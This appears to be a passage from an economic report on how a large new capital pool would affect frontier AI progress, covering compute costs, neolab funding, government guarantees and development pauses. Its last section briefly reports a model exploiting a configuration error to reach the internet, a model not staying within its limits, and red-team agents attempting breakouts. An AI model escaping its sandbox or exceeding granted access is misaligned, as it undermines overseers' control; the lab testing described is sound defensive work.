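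If rivals raised another $200 billion between them, total spending would reach $1.7 trillion. The table compares this with the cases of replacement, using the same elasticities as before:

| What happens to the new $200 billion | Net extra spending | Rise in compute | Time saved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of it replaces other money | $60 billion | 2% | 4 days |
| Half of it replaces other money | $100 billion | 4% | 7 days |
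| It replaces nothing | $200 billion | 7% | 13 days |
| Rivals match it | $400 billion | 14% | 24 days |

Rival labs won't necessarily match the new money, though. Labs in Gan's model choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research, weighing the prize for winning against a risk of catastrophe that they all share. Whether one lab's speed changes the others' choices depends on how large the prize is compared with what every lab keeps if it loses. In the main case, a small change in one lab's speed doesn't change its rivals' choices. The model leaves out fundraising, so it can't show whether investors would supply the matching money.

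New money could also create an additional competitor. In the same model, labs put 11% of their compute into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. With the fourth lab, the time from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists drops from 18 months to 14.6. This result assumes that each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total risk when there are more labs. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of risk, competitive pressure is strongest with three labs, and a fourth would not necessarily make the others go faster.

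Long-term contracts with the pool could increase the effect by persuading suppliers to build more factories. If this raised the supply elasticity from 1 to 3, the time saved would rise from 13 days to 19. A pool that committed its money in advance would therefore buy more compute than one that spent the same sum year by year and might leave.

### Have investors backed new challengers?

In 2025, Kevin Zhang argued in East Wind's *Capital and Industry* that the set of serious competitors in frontier AI was already settled, and that no new pool of capital was likely to back another. Training had become too expensive for all but the largest funds, and the big technology companies were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year. That November, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* raised similar doubts about researchers leaving large labs to start their own.

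Investors have since given a great deal of money to such *neolabs*, new companies that put research ahead of products. The Economist counted 29 of them, founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Some of the largest are:

| Lab | Money raised | What it is trying to do |
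|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion in total | Build safe superintelligence as its only product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | Build AI that extends human will and judgement |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Use AI agents to improve its own models, then solve problems in science and engineering |
| Mirendil | $200 million in June 2026, $1 billion in November | Build autonomous AI systems |
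| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million in January 2026, then $1 billion | Train and run AI with less data and compute |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion, March 2026 | Build AI that understands the physical world |

CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* describes Discovery Loop's plans. Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026) gives Mirendil's funding rounds. The figures for the last two labs come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

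So Zhang was wrong if he meant that nobody would pay for new labs, but so far he has been right about scale. The $23 billion is less than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would pay for about 0.14 gigawatts of compute for a year, with nothing left for salaries, while OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Much of the money comes from existing investors rather than a new pool. Kleiner Perkins, a long-established venture capital firm, backed Mirendil, Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes. Incumbent technology companies are also buying stakes in companies that could succeed them. Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes, and Google or its parent company took part in two of the rounds.

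Zhang's essay was less accurate about China. He expected the country's AI start-ups to fall into "premature irrelevance" instead of innovating, because local investors couldn't supply a billion dollars or more to each of them. By July 2026, one of those start-ups, Moonshot, was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation. Its new model, Kimi K3, had drawn so many customers that the company stopped taking new ones, according to Newcomer's *high stakes battle over china policy*.

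A pool of $200 billion a year would be large enough to test the rest of Zhang's claim. The reader who replied to him estimated that a five-gigawatt campus for a single company would cost about $200 billion, including $140 billion of computing hardware. The reader thought this cost would soon keep out almost everyone. The pool could pay for one such campus every year.

### Is money for untried approaches worth more?

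Zhang accepted that a newcomer could still win with a better design, a method that made today's models obsolete, or a related technology such as robotics. His reader disagreed, arguing that large labs would copy a newcomer's discovery before the newcomer could build a data centre. When OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced models that reason at length before answering, every major lab soon adopted the technique, and those with the most compute gained the most from it.

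If incumbents copy a neolab's discoveries within months, that is a good argument against investing in the neolab, but it makes the neolab's research more valuable to the field. The discoveries reach the frontier without the neolab having to build anything.

By a rough estimate, $200 billion spread evenly saves 13 days, or about an hour and a half per billion dollars. Doubling the efficiency of every lab's algorithms would save about three months, if compute and algorithms otherwise keep improving at their recent rates. A billion-dollar research project with a better than 1-in-1,500 chance of achieving that doubling would therefore save more time on average than a billion dollars of extra scale. Kortum and Lerner's study of venture capital and patents also supports funding newcomers.

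The comparison assumes that nobody else would have made the discovery. If an established lab would have found the same method a year later, the project helps only with milestones that AI reaches during that year. The next project funded may also be much less promising than those investors have already chosen. An oversubscribed funding round suggests that the best-known researchers can already raise the money they ask for.

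Qualified researchers would run short long before the money did. Discovery Loop has 43 people on its founding team, or $28 million in funding per person. The whole new pool would be 17 times the roughly $11.5 billion a year raised by the neolabs in The Economist's count, but there aren't 17 times as many researchers with original ideas and the experience to test them. The first few billion dollars spent on untried approaches could easily do more than the same sum spent on scale, but the hundredth billion almost certainly would not.

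### Governments as funders

A government can provide $200 billion of support without spending $200 billion, by guaranteeing loans as chip suppliers do.

Nvidia's support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio shows what a private guarantor can do and what its limits are. In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion backstop for a ten-gigawatt site, which came with $350 billion of financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). A month later, the first commitment had shrunk to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The final agreement covers nine buildings and at most $105 billion.

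The guarantees also start late. According to Perera's *Who Pays First* (2026), each applies only once its building is complete and ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 financial year, which begins at the end of January 2028. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that financing, land, power and the purchase of compute must also already be under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The promise of a guarantee can help a developer borrow, but lenders still bear the risk that the developer never finishes the building.

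A government could take on that construction risk more easily than Nvidia. Its credit doesn't depend on chip sales, so it would be less likely to get into financial trouble at the same time as the borrower. In return, it might ask for jobs, security or a say in how labs use the compute, rather than the promise OpenAI made to Nvidia that the campus would use only Nvidia's equipment.

So far, the US government has mostly bought shares. It holds stakes in 41 companies and has committed about $10 billion, most of it to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). That is a twentieth of the pool in the example, and little of it was new money. Of the $8.9 billion for Intel in August 2025, $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, and the rest came from a programme called Secure Enclave,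 according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). In effect, the government bought shares with money it had planned to give away. The stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026, a gain for taxpayers, but the rise in the share price did not fund any factories.

In late 2026, President Trump also considered a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026) points out that Nvidia has no grants to convert into a stake. Nvidia had just earned $64.9 billion in one quarter and hardly needs a new shareholder's money. If the government bought existing shares, the cash would go to the sellers, not to Nvidia.

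Governments can also pay for public compute, which can help universities and small companies that can't afford their own. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors, with €20 billion for large shared computing centres. If a government spent the example's $200 billion on chips for universities and small companies, existing buyers would get 7% less compute, just as they do when one lab receives all the money. The leading labs would slow down slightly unless the new users made discoveries that the labs could use.

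Tax breaks are the least controlled form of public money, because their cost grows with whatever companies decide to buy. Texas expected its exemption for data centres to cost $14.6 million over the 2014–15 budget and now expects $3.3 billion over the next two-year budget. Governments can withdraw support when voters object, much as private investors leave when returns fall. In November 2026 a majority of Texas state senators signed on to a bill to repeal the exemption. Ohio's governor had already stopped considering new applications for tax breaks in May.

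The most useful thing a government can offer AI developers may be power or permits rather than money. At the Ohio site, the US government controls the power and Japan is paying for it under a trade deal. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all spoken to the commerce secretary about the site. Congress was also considering a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. In an opinion piece opposing the bill, *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it a "covert bailout" because it would help AI companies without openly spending public funds. Both sides could agree, though, that a permit or a power connection can be worth more to a developer than another loan.

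### Limits that more money does not remove

Several delays at leading labs in 2026 had nothing to do with funding. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

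OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests.

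If every frontier lab stopped research for two weeks, the delay would cancel out the time that the new $200 billion saves in a year. The actual pauses delayed research by less than that, because they covered only some of the work at two companies and OpenAI gave much of the freed compute to other models.

Money can shorten such pauses a little. OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and a richer lab could run more of these teams. But engineers still have to understand and fix each flaw, and outsiders need time to check the fixes. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found in its production systems, but neither group had verified the fixes by late October.

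Safety work that takes a fixed amount of time takes up a larger share of development time as other research speeds up. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months, two of which go to security work that money can't shorten. With the whole $200 billion, the lab in the example would finish the other ten months of work in six. The generation would then take eight months, making the lab 1.5 times as fast as before instead of 1.7 times. If the security work took six of the twelve months, the lab would be only 1.25 times as fast.
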